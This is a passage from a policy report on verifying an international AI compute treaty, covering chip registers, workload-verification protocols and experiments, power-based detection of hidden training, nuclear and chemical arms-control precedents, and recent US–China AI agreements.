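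Rahman's recommended countermeasures are chip registers, whistleblower programmes, ordinary intelligence work, and limits on both the computing power and the memory of unregistered clusters. A register is especially useful because distributed training wastes compute, so anyone cheating this way has to obtain more chips. Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic or limiting connection speeds to help little.

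Others are more pessimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that within a decade, distributed training could make the largest training runs hard to detect. It also cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere.

Tracking chips at the factory would also miss those made before an agreement. Chips typically last between three and six years, according to Epoch AI, so a hidden stock would shrink if the treaty stopped anyone from replenishing it. But delaying an agreement would make the initial search harder, because the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

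Developers can often get better answers from a model by spending more compute on inference. This weakens any limit on training, because a model trained below the limit may perform like one trained above it. Counting chips alone would also understate how fast inference is improving. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on inference would have to be more invasive than their limits on training.

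### Measured inputs and guesses

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of an H100 | 10¹⁵ operations per second | Manufacturer's specification |
| Share of that speed used in training | 40% | Assumption; MIRI's draft uses 50% |
| Power per H100 | 1.4 kilowatts | About 1 kilowatt from measurements of servers; the rest is an assumption about cooling |
| Smallest site that satellites reliably reveal | 10 megawatts | One test, with four missed sites |
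| World stock of chips | 20.2 million | Estimate from revenue, prices and company statements |
| Share of diverted chips that investigators detect | 25% | Guess, with a range of 10% to 80% |
| Improvement in algorithms | 3 times a year | Estimate from past models; the future rate is a guess |
| Efficiency of training across many sites | Varies with the number of sites | Small experiments, extrapolated to much larger runs |
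| Size at which a training run becomes dangerous | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in different proposals | Guess |

The physical inputs are the most reliable. Parshall allows between 30% and 110% extra power for cooling, so an H100 would need about 1.3 to 2.1 kilowatts and the first example would need 38 to 61 megawatts. Satellites could reveal a site of either size if nobody concealed it. The choice of limit matters far more, because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs a thousand times as many chips as a run of 10²⁴ over the same period.

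## Protocols and experiments for checking what AI chips are used for

A register of chips shows how much computing a country could do, but not what its chips are doing. Workload verification means checking that declared chips ran the computations their owner says they ran. (Finding undeclared chips is a separate task.) Most proposals follow four steps:

1. The prover records what its chips did. For a training run, the record includes the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way, called checkpoints.
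2. The prover gives the verifier a hash of each record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, and changing a single character of the file gives a different hash. The prover has now committed to its records without revealing them.
3. The verifier picks some of the records at random.
4. Equipment that both sides trust repeats the work in those records and compares the results.

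### Shavit's 2023 protocol

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a large language model, set out an early and detailed protocol for checking what AI chips are used for. The protocol would change the chips' control software so that it pauses each chip at random moments, copies the part of the AI model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy. The owner couldn't swap in a harmless model beforehand, because they wouldn't know when the next copy was due.

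Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce a training record that leads to the exact copy that was hashed. A false record would be very unlikely to do so, because the copy contains millions of numbers that depend on the data, the settings and the order of training.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original. The verifier would instead pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrain from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, and check whether the result is close to the later one.

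Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, each of which stores a hash every ten days on average. Inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days:

1. At full speed, the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, so the company needs at least 3,800 chips for 30 days, or 3.8% of its stock.
2. Over 30 days, about 95% of those chips store at least one hash.
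3. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence.
4. Inspecting 63 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. That is about 770 chips a year.

The number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of chips. Shavit estimates that a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. By Epoch AI's count, the world already has about twice as many AI chips as Shavit assumed.

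A copy made before the run passes the limit cannot prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped the run at that point. The 90% chance therefore applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, although a treaty could allow for this by setting a lower limit.

The protocol was only a design, and Shavit listed several problems it left unsolved. The control software could not distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. A well-funded and determined cheat could fool every existing method of checking training records.

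### Testing whether a model learned from the declared data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the problem of false records. A language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage gradually fades. The paper's main test uses this pattern. If the prover trained on the declared data between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should perform noticeably better on that data than the earlier one.

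The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on about 8.8 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and then simulated several kinds of cheating. The test detected records stitched together from two training runs and checkpoints that had been calculated rather than produced by training. It needed 1% of the data, and the new checks together would add about 1.3% to the cost of a training run. The pattern was clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters.

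A cheat might also try to design a false training record that ends at the right model. To prevent this, the protocol uses a hash of the training data to set the order of the examples and the model's random starting point. Changing even one example would change both.

The test can't reveal training data that the prover never declared, because the verifier has no copy to test. Retraining part of the run did reveal such data, but a verifier who retrains only a few parts could miss a modest amount of it. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on to train AI agents. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so the data don't exist in advance.

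The experiment also used little compute. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 1.5 million times as much.

### How many records to check

If 1% of the prover's records are false, a single random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the total number of records, so 300 would be enough for 100,000 records or a billion.

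| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The prover commits to every record before anyone chooses the sample, and can't predict the choice.
- A false record always fails its check. If the check catches only half of them, 300 checks find one with 78% probability instead of 95%.
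- An honest record always passes. If 1% of honest records fail for technical reasons, 300 checks produce about three false alarms, and the verifier must investigate each one.
- The records cover all the work. Sampling can't find a computation that the prover never recorded.
- The violation touches enough records. If a prover can achieve its aim by falsifying one record in 10,000, then 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it.

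### Working prototypes that repeat the work

Honest records can fail a check because computers round their results. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition can change with the chip's type or workload. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same input in 1,000 attempts, even though it was set to always pick the most likely word.

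Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates these differences and measures them. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, using a list of random numbers. If the prover and verifier use the same list, their choices agree for more than 98% of tokens, and a score measures how far apart they were on the rest. The method does not raise the provider's costs. Checking an answer costs less than generating it, because the verifier can process the finished answer all at once, often three to five times as fast as the model wrote it.

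The experiments covered three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, with the false alarm rate capped at 1%. For the smaller models, a few hundred tokens were enough to detect that a provider had substituted a heavily compressed version. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With the largest model, the standard method could not reliably detect the smallest changes when the provider and verifier used different types of chip.

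This matters for a treaty because compressed models need less computing power. A company that declared the full model but secretly ran a compressed one could use the spare capacity for something else. Karvonen and colleagues tried one simple way to fool their method and did not succeed, but they did not test it against cheating that a state had designed to evade it.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) remove the differences altogether. In *OPEN-1B*, they trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters using software that fixes the order of every sum. Anyone can repeat any step of the training on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and the result should match to the last digit. The verifier then needs no margin of error that a cheat could exploit. Fixing the order makes the chips somewhat slower. The researchers also published all their data and a checkpoint for every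 100 steps, which few companies and no army would do.

Similar tools exist for other parts of verification. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable on a fixed set-up. Its speed is comparable to that of commercial systems when most of the work is generating text. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the arithmetic of Nvidia's chips on an ordinary processor, so an auditor might not need the same chips as the company.

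In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) combined recording, committing, sampling and repeating into one working system for checking fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Their prototype, which used a model with 7 billion parameters, caught a false record during a random audit. Checks aimed at particular steps also caught skipped work and other false reports. In separate experiments, they exactly repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

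Their figures show that a small violation in a short run is hard to catch. An auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of picking an altered step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of picking at least one if there are ten. Each check also takes more computation than the step itself, because the auditor has to repeat everything from the last checkpoint up to that step.

To improve these odds, Xia and colleagues checked steps more often if their recorded statistics looked unusual. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut audit time by 49% for one kind of altered setting and 67% for another. For skipped steps, which mostly looked normal, the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks. The researchers also knew which steps they had altered when they set the number of checks, and a real auditor would not know this. A prover who understood the method would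 try to make violations look normal, so a treaty should not depend on these savings.

### Finding undeclared work from power use

Repeating a sample shows that the declared work happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. Three experiments in 2026 tried to recognise hidden training from physical signals:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second.
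- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and took 10 million readings a second.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of probe but trained the detector only on permitted work, so that it flags anything unfamiliar. The verifier doesn't have to guess in advance how someone might cheat.

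| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nine types, up to eight chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Largest model | At least 70 billion parameters | 21 billion | 168 million |
| Data | 1,404 runs | 1,610 five-second recordings | 23.4 hours of recordings |
| Accuracy on ordinary work | 98.2% | 97% | At least 99.9% of training detected |
| Hardest disguised training | 43–87% detected | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
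| False alarms | 3.06% | Part of the 3% of errors | One in 8.8 hours |
| Untested | Falsified readings | Other types of chip | Large models; a cheat who adapts to the detector |

These results are better than some experts expected. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be hard to classify the work of a state's chips from measurements such as power use, though brief access to the code might help. Kimpson's method also requires some access, since inspectors must first record permitted work on the operator's own chips.

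The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run that would normally take 100 days would take between 139 and 323 days. The extra time gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies a longer window to find it.

False alarms would be a serious problem in a large data centre. If each of 10,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 27,000 a day, though this estimate is rough because Kimpson observed only one false alarm. The verifier could investigate only when many chips raised alarms together, because a large training run needs thousands of chips. The largest of these experiments used eight chips, too few to test this approach at that scale.

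The methods also depend on trustworthy measurements. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't falsify the chips' readings, but ensuring this would require secure hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) studies tests that don't need trusted control software or the manufacturer's counters. An outside probe avoids relying on the chips' own readings, but someone has to install and guard it.

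Kimpson's detector depends on the quality of its recordings of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during those recordings, the detector may learn to accept training and miss it later. Inspectors can test the detector by running some training themselves, but this doesn't expose every kind of corruption in the recordings. They would also need to control what the chips do while the recordings are made.

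Identifying a type of work is easier than measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculated how much computing an operator could hide from a power meter. The energy an Nvidia A100 chip used per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on numerical precision. An operator could therefore do the declared work more efficiently than the verifier expected and use the saved energy for undeclared work.

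The study reports hidden work as a share of everything the machine could do in the declared number format. With a power meter alone, the largest share that the verifier can't rule out is between 41% and 116%. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. The share falls to 5.9% if the verifier can also repeat the declared work under known conditions and the strictest of the study's other restrictions apply.

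The 10,000 chips in the earlier example can perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. If the A100 results applied to them, a power meter alone could miss at least 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than enough to break a limit of 10²⁵. With the added checks, the amount missed would be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the limit. Power meters and repeated work are therefore much more useful together than either is alone. Kimpson and colleagues took their energy readings from the chips' own counters in a laboratory, so a field test with independent meters is still necessary.

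### Designs on paper: network taps and secure chips

A verifier could also watch the data that enter and leave a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this purpose but have not built it. It would work as follows:

1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the device.
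2. The device rewrites technical details of each message, such as its timing, in which someone could hide information.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. The prover keeps the contents.
4. An optical splitter, which simply divides the light in a cable, gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover can thus confirm that no secrets are leaving.
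5. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The prover supplies the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks that the declared model really produced those answers.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. This is an advantage because a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues concluded that no single method could assure a buyer that a capable state had not tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

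The device would make it harder to send the results of hidden work out of the data centre, which is useful because a secretly trained model is worth little if nobody can use it. It wouldn't stop the work itself, and someone could carry the model out on a storage drive, so guards and cameras would have to cover the building as well. The prover could also hide information in the ordinary requests going into the data centre, because the device does not rewrite them.

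Traffic between the chips would reveal more, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data. Cankaya and colleagues leave this traffic to later work. Baker and colleagues include taps on it in their six layers of verification, but they list analyzing it as an unsolved problem. The verifier would have to show that a group of chips ran only the declared work, even if the operator had tried to disguise other work.

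Secure hardware could check the chips directly. The sealed monitoring device that Scher and Thiergart rated has a separate secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor can compare the chip's memory with the declared work and control which other chips it connects to. The device's case destroys the chip if anyone tries to open it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares data sources for such a device, including memory, instructions, network traffic and power, and mentions a prototype that takes detailed power measurements.

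A prototype that measures power is still far from a device that can withstand attacks by an intelligence agency with unlimited time and physical access. Baker and colleagues call for open designs that many experts have examined, and for a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its design. Until such methods exist, a verifier would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be a company in the rival state.

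### Keeping the prover's secrets

Hashes hide the prover's records until the verifier selects some of them, but someone then has to examine the selected records. In the audits by Xia and colleagues, the auditor sees the model and the data. That may be acceptable when the auditor is a customer who has paid for the training, but not when it is a rival government.

Shavit proposed a neutral group of computers that both sides trust and that is disconnected from outside networks. The prover would load the selected records there. The computers would confirm that the records match their hashes, repeat the work, test whether it obeyed the rules and report only whether each record passed. Someone trying to smuggle secrets out through 300 of these pass-or-fail reports could send at most 300 bits, about 38 characters of text.

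Such a facility would need about 1,000 chips running all the time to repeat 1% of the work of a data centre with 100,000 similar chips. Each side would also want to be sure the other had not tampered with the equipment. Baker and colleagues still list these facilities among the things that need building.

Cryptography could in principle remove the need for a shared facility. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it, but these proofs are slow to produce. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one system needed about half an hour to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a proof for an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days.

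A government may worry that a rival's probe could be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to work out the structure of AI models, and other researchers have reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. But Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings, so the two sides could agree on a slower probe, which would probably reveal less. They could also let the prover inspect everything the probe recorded.

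### Embedded evaluators as a trial of human inspection

All these methods could be used alongside human evaluators. Scher and Thiergart hope that access can make up for missing technology. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, which offers an early chance to test how far it can do so inside a frontier AI company.

Amodei's plan and ABC News's report describe the evaluators' access but not how well they catch false declarations. Both sources show that a company is willing to admit outsiders, at least those it finds acceptable. Anthropic has reasons to cooperate, but treaty inspectors would have to plan for a host that tries to deceive them.

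The company could learn much more by testing the evaluators. Suppose a small team secretly gave 20 computing jobs false descriptions, mixed them with thousands of honest ones, and asked the evaluators to find them. If the evaluators found all 20, the company could be 95% confident that they would detect at least 86% of such jobs. The company could also record how many honest jobs the evaluators wrongly suspected, how long each check took and which secrets they had to see. A second team that knew the evaluators' methods could then try to hide 20 more.

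## Comparisons with nuclear and chemical arms control

States have accepted international inspections of nuclear sites since the 1960s and of chemical plants since the 1990s. Several researchers have used this history to judge whether states could verify an AI treaty. Its value as evidence depends on whether AI resembles the earlier technologies in the ways that made inspection work.

### How nuclear inspectors work

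Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply. In June 2025 the IAEA had agreements in force with 191 states, called safeguards agreements, that set out its powers to inspect.

The main method is material accountancy, in which inspectors check a state's own records of its nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the process. (Mauricio Baker later led the RAND review of verification methods.)

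1. The state declares its nuclear sites and reports how much uranium and plutonium each one holds.
2. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. They compare the building with its declared design, count and weigh containers, and take samples.
3. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched stored material. If nobody has, the last count still holds.
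4. The agency asks the state to explain any discrepancy, and can report serious cases to the UN Security Council.

Nuclear inspectors combine quick checks with precise ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Suppose a state wants to take that much from a store of 1,000 cans holding 2 kilograms each. If it empties four cans, inspectors can find them by quickly weighing every can. If it takes 1% from each of 400 cans, a quick check may miss the loss, but precise measurements of five random cans have a 92% chance of including an altered one. The agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material. Its verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million.

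### The gap that Iraq exposed

Until the 1990s, inspectors looked almost entirely at declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had come close to making a nuclear weapon in secret, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. According to Baker, the negotiators who designed the system had expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites, and had thought that governments would never accept wider inspections.

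Governments did accept them after Iraq. Since 1997 the agency has offered states an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location, usually at 24 hours' notice, and test surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The agency still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. For 2021, it had not finished checking for secret activities in 60 of the 132 states that had adopted the protocol.

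### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 of the agency's tools and looked for an AI counterpart to each. The study considers how complex a tool would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to use it, and how long it would take to set up. Krawec discusses three tools in detail:

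| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, updated twice a day and checked by analysts | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High: independent researchers could build it |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state owes | Developers publish more about incidents, audits and compute use | Medium: developers must agree |
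| Complete list of the nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low: nobody has the authority to demand it |

These ratings depend mostly on whose consent a tool needs. Scher and Thiergart rated counting chips in declared data centres much higher because they assumed governments would consent.

The database is the easiest of the three tools to copy, but it is the least important in the nuclear system. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses its database to cross-check what states declare and what inspectors measure. An AI database would have no official inventory to check against. It could help outside researchers notice a new data centre or an unexplained chip shipment, but they couldn't use it to confirm that a country had declared all its chips.

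Inventories, seals, cameras and checks on a building's design could carry over from nuclear inspections to AI agreements with some changes. Radiation detectors would not carry over, and Baker finds no obvious AI counterpart to the tests for nuclear particles. Baker also points out that nuclear inspectors have never had to work out what a computer was doing.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a new body modelled partly on the IAEA. It would register every high-performance AI chip at the factory and track it through each sale. Auditors would visit large data centres, and a state could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious one. The body itself might have no power to punish a government, so other states and suppliers would instead withhold chips, software or manufacturing equipment.

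The proposal relies on a generous reading of the IAEA's record. Al Ramiah and colleagues credit the agency with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment sites, but Baker concludes that its ordinary safeguards failed to reveal secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. A chip registry would probably miss unregistered chips in the same way.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states will accept inspections of a civilian industry. Its 193 members declare relevant factories and chemicals every year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit declared sites and take samples, and any member can ask for a surprise inspection of another member. The inspectors have verified the destruction of virtually all declared stockpiles, although enforcement has been difficult in cases such as Syria.

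The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and members are supposed to settle suspicions by consulting one another. In a separate study of earlier treaties, Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. They conclude that strong inspection powers are essential.

The Soviet case shows that a treaty without inspections can fail, but it does not show that inspections would have prevented the failure. Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War, even with UN inspectors in the country, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Biological agents are microscopic, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.

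Chemical arms control is a better precedent for rules on large-scale AI training than for rules on who may possess a model. Large-scale training takes place in large data centres, which are fixed industrial sites that inspectors can visit, like chemical plants. Once trained, a model is easy to copy and hide, like a biological agent.

### When inspection reveals too much

Arms races are expensive for both sides, yet states rarely agree to avoid them. A state could ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. An agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack or overthrow.

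Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Suppose that in each period a secret effort costs 2 and has a 10% chance of success, and that success is worth 100. The expected gain from cheating is 10 − 2 = 8. The agreement is worth 20 to the state, which loses that amount if inspectors catch it or if it succeeds and reveals its new weapon. If inspectors catch an unfinished effort with probability *p*, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*). This reaches 8 when *p* is one third, so inspectors need at least a 33% chance of catching the effort in each period. If inspections become too dangerous to the state at a 25% detection rate, no agreement is possible. (The figures are invented, and the sum leaves out the model's discount for future payoffs.)

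Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations:

- Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam's palaces and the security service that protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials worried about this.
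- The great powers between the world wars. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would show how low its military stocks had fallen. The powers did limit large warships, which took years to build in the open and needed no inspectors.
- The Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles used narrower methods. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

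The missile sensor is the closest precedent for the privacy-preserving checks that researchers are designing for AI chips. If those checks work, AI could be better suited to arms control than most weapons, because a verifier would learn whether a computation was allowed and little else. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be less dangerous at civilian sites that hold few military secrets, which describes many commercial data centres. But the AI checks are unproven and far more complicated than a sensor at a factory gate.

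Military use would make AI much harder to control by agreement. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 weapon technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how widely armies and industry use the technology. They find that agreements have almost always failed when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, as with drones and cyber weapons, because inspections close enough to tell the uses apart would reveal too many other secrets. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but they are few and isolated enough for states to tolerate inspectors.

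AI is not one of the 24, and the study leaves out components such as microprocessors. But AI chips look the same whatever they are computing, and armies are finding more uses for AI, so AI seems to be moving into the worst category. A treaty limited to the largest commercial data centres might avoid this problem if armies and intelligence agencies did their secret work elsewhere. The verifier would then need another way to show that the secret sites were too small to matter.

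### Where AI is easier to check, and where it is harder

Baker concludes that verifying rules on large-scale training would pose problems no worse than those states managed with nuclear weapons, provided that researchers first develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and states set up a limited system that they could easily strengthen. Finding a secure way to check the chips is most of the technical problem, so the conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

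Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can find long afterwards. Chips leave no such trace, but they are made in so few places that new ones are easier to track than uranium, which many countries mine.

Accountancy also works less well for computing. A state that diverts plutonium leaves a shortage that a later inspection can reveal, but a forbidden training run uses up no chips, so the inventory still balances.

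A violation can also happen faster. In the earlier example, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP took 29,000 H100 chips 100 days. A declared data centre with 290,000 chips could finish the same run in about ten days if the work scaled perfectly, so an inspector who came once a month might arrive too late. In the model above, doubling the chance of success in each period to 20% raises the detection rate inspectors need from 33% to 88%. Verifying training in a large data centre would therefore require equipment that records continuously, with inspectors visiting mainly to check the equipment.

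Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to verification than it may seem. International inspectors already visit privately owned nuclear and chemical plants, and the IAEA reported in 1998 that it had had no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to open their own commercial plants to inspection too. AI companies may have more to lose from a leak, since a stolen model can be used immediately.

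The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for inspections between the leading powers, because it lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and requires inspections mainly of the others. An AI treaty would have to bind the leading powers. The later missile treaties are better precedents. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) told each other where their missiles were and accepted between 10 and 28 inspections a year.

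AI's civilian value is a harder problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states access to nuclear energy in return for forgoing nuclear weapons, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a similar bargain for AI. But a nuclear power station doesn't need weapons-grade uranium, whereas the large training run that a treaty forbids might produce the most useful commercial model.

A cruder rule might be easier to verify. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, so that nobody would have had to tell the two apart. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on building very large data centres for any purpose. Just as states once counted each other's warships, they could check much of this by satellite, but everyone would also lose the civilian computing.

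Time may be the greatest difference between nuclear and AI verification. The IAEA began work about ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty and at first inspected only some research reactors. It could not look for secret sites until about forty years after its founding. Baker found that the agency could adopt some changes, such as new equipment, by majority vote, but that wider inspection powers needed each state's ratification and spread much more slowly. An AI treaty could save years by letting its inspectors adopt new methods without further ratification, but governments might be less willing to sign a treaty whose inspections could become more intrusive without their consent.

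### What a few cases can show

According to Baker, the strongest verification systems for nuclear weapons have had no known major failures. But each has faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. A system that caught three cheats out of three might still have a true detection rate of only 37%, since at that rate it would have a 5% chance of catching all three. The record also omits any cheats who were never discovered.

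Baker argues that few nuclear weapons are likely to have stayed secret, because states usually build them to deter others and so want others to know about them. This argument is less reassuring for AI, because a government could use a secretly trained model for research or hacking and gain more by never revealing it.

It is also hard to tell why an agreement succeeded. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that long-range missiles had also become easier to tell apart from civilian rockets. For AI, the first explanation supports investing in better sensors, and the second supports rules that make permitted data centres look different from forbidden ones.

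The 1987 missile treaty has the same problem. Less intrusive inspections helped, but the Soviet Union also had a new leader. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues in a later book that political changes such as a new leader can make arms control possible. Three sets of negotiations can show that fear of inspections sometimes prevents agreements, but not how often it is the main reason. Vaynman and Volpe cover all 24 technologies, which reduces the risk of picking only cases that fit their argument. However, they still had to judge each technology knowing how its negotiations had ended.

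Sceptics think better inspections would make little difference. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It also argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The 1987 treaty gives this view only partial support. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Twenty-six years after the treaty took effect, Washington publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The United States later withdrew, so detecting the violation did not save the agreement.

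## Evidence on whether governments would accept verification

Governments have sometimes accepted inspectors under arms control agreements, but that doesn't show whether the United States and China would accept them for AI. The best evidence is what the two governments have done. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Neither that agreement nor their earlier ones on AI let either country inspect the other's data centres.

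### What the United States and China have agreed

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began in Geneva in May 2024. Their results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Success was uncertain because talks with the United States on AI and nuclear security could divide China from Russia.

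The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing to start a new dialogue. They added the incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington in September.

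| Date | What the two sides agreed | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | To meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks | None |
| Later in 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | None |
| May 2026 | To hold a new dialogue on AI | None |
| September 2026 | To set up a channel for AI incidents | None announced |
| November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military decisions (according to the US Treasury Secretary) | None mentioned |

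ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council describing the September agreement in almost the same words. Both promised the incident channel and a dialogue on risks and benefits, but the White House referred to "super intelligence" where the State Council referred to AI. If they mean different technologies, they may disagree about which incidents to report. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

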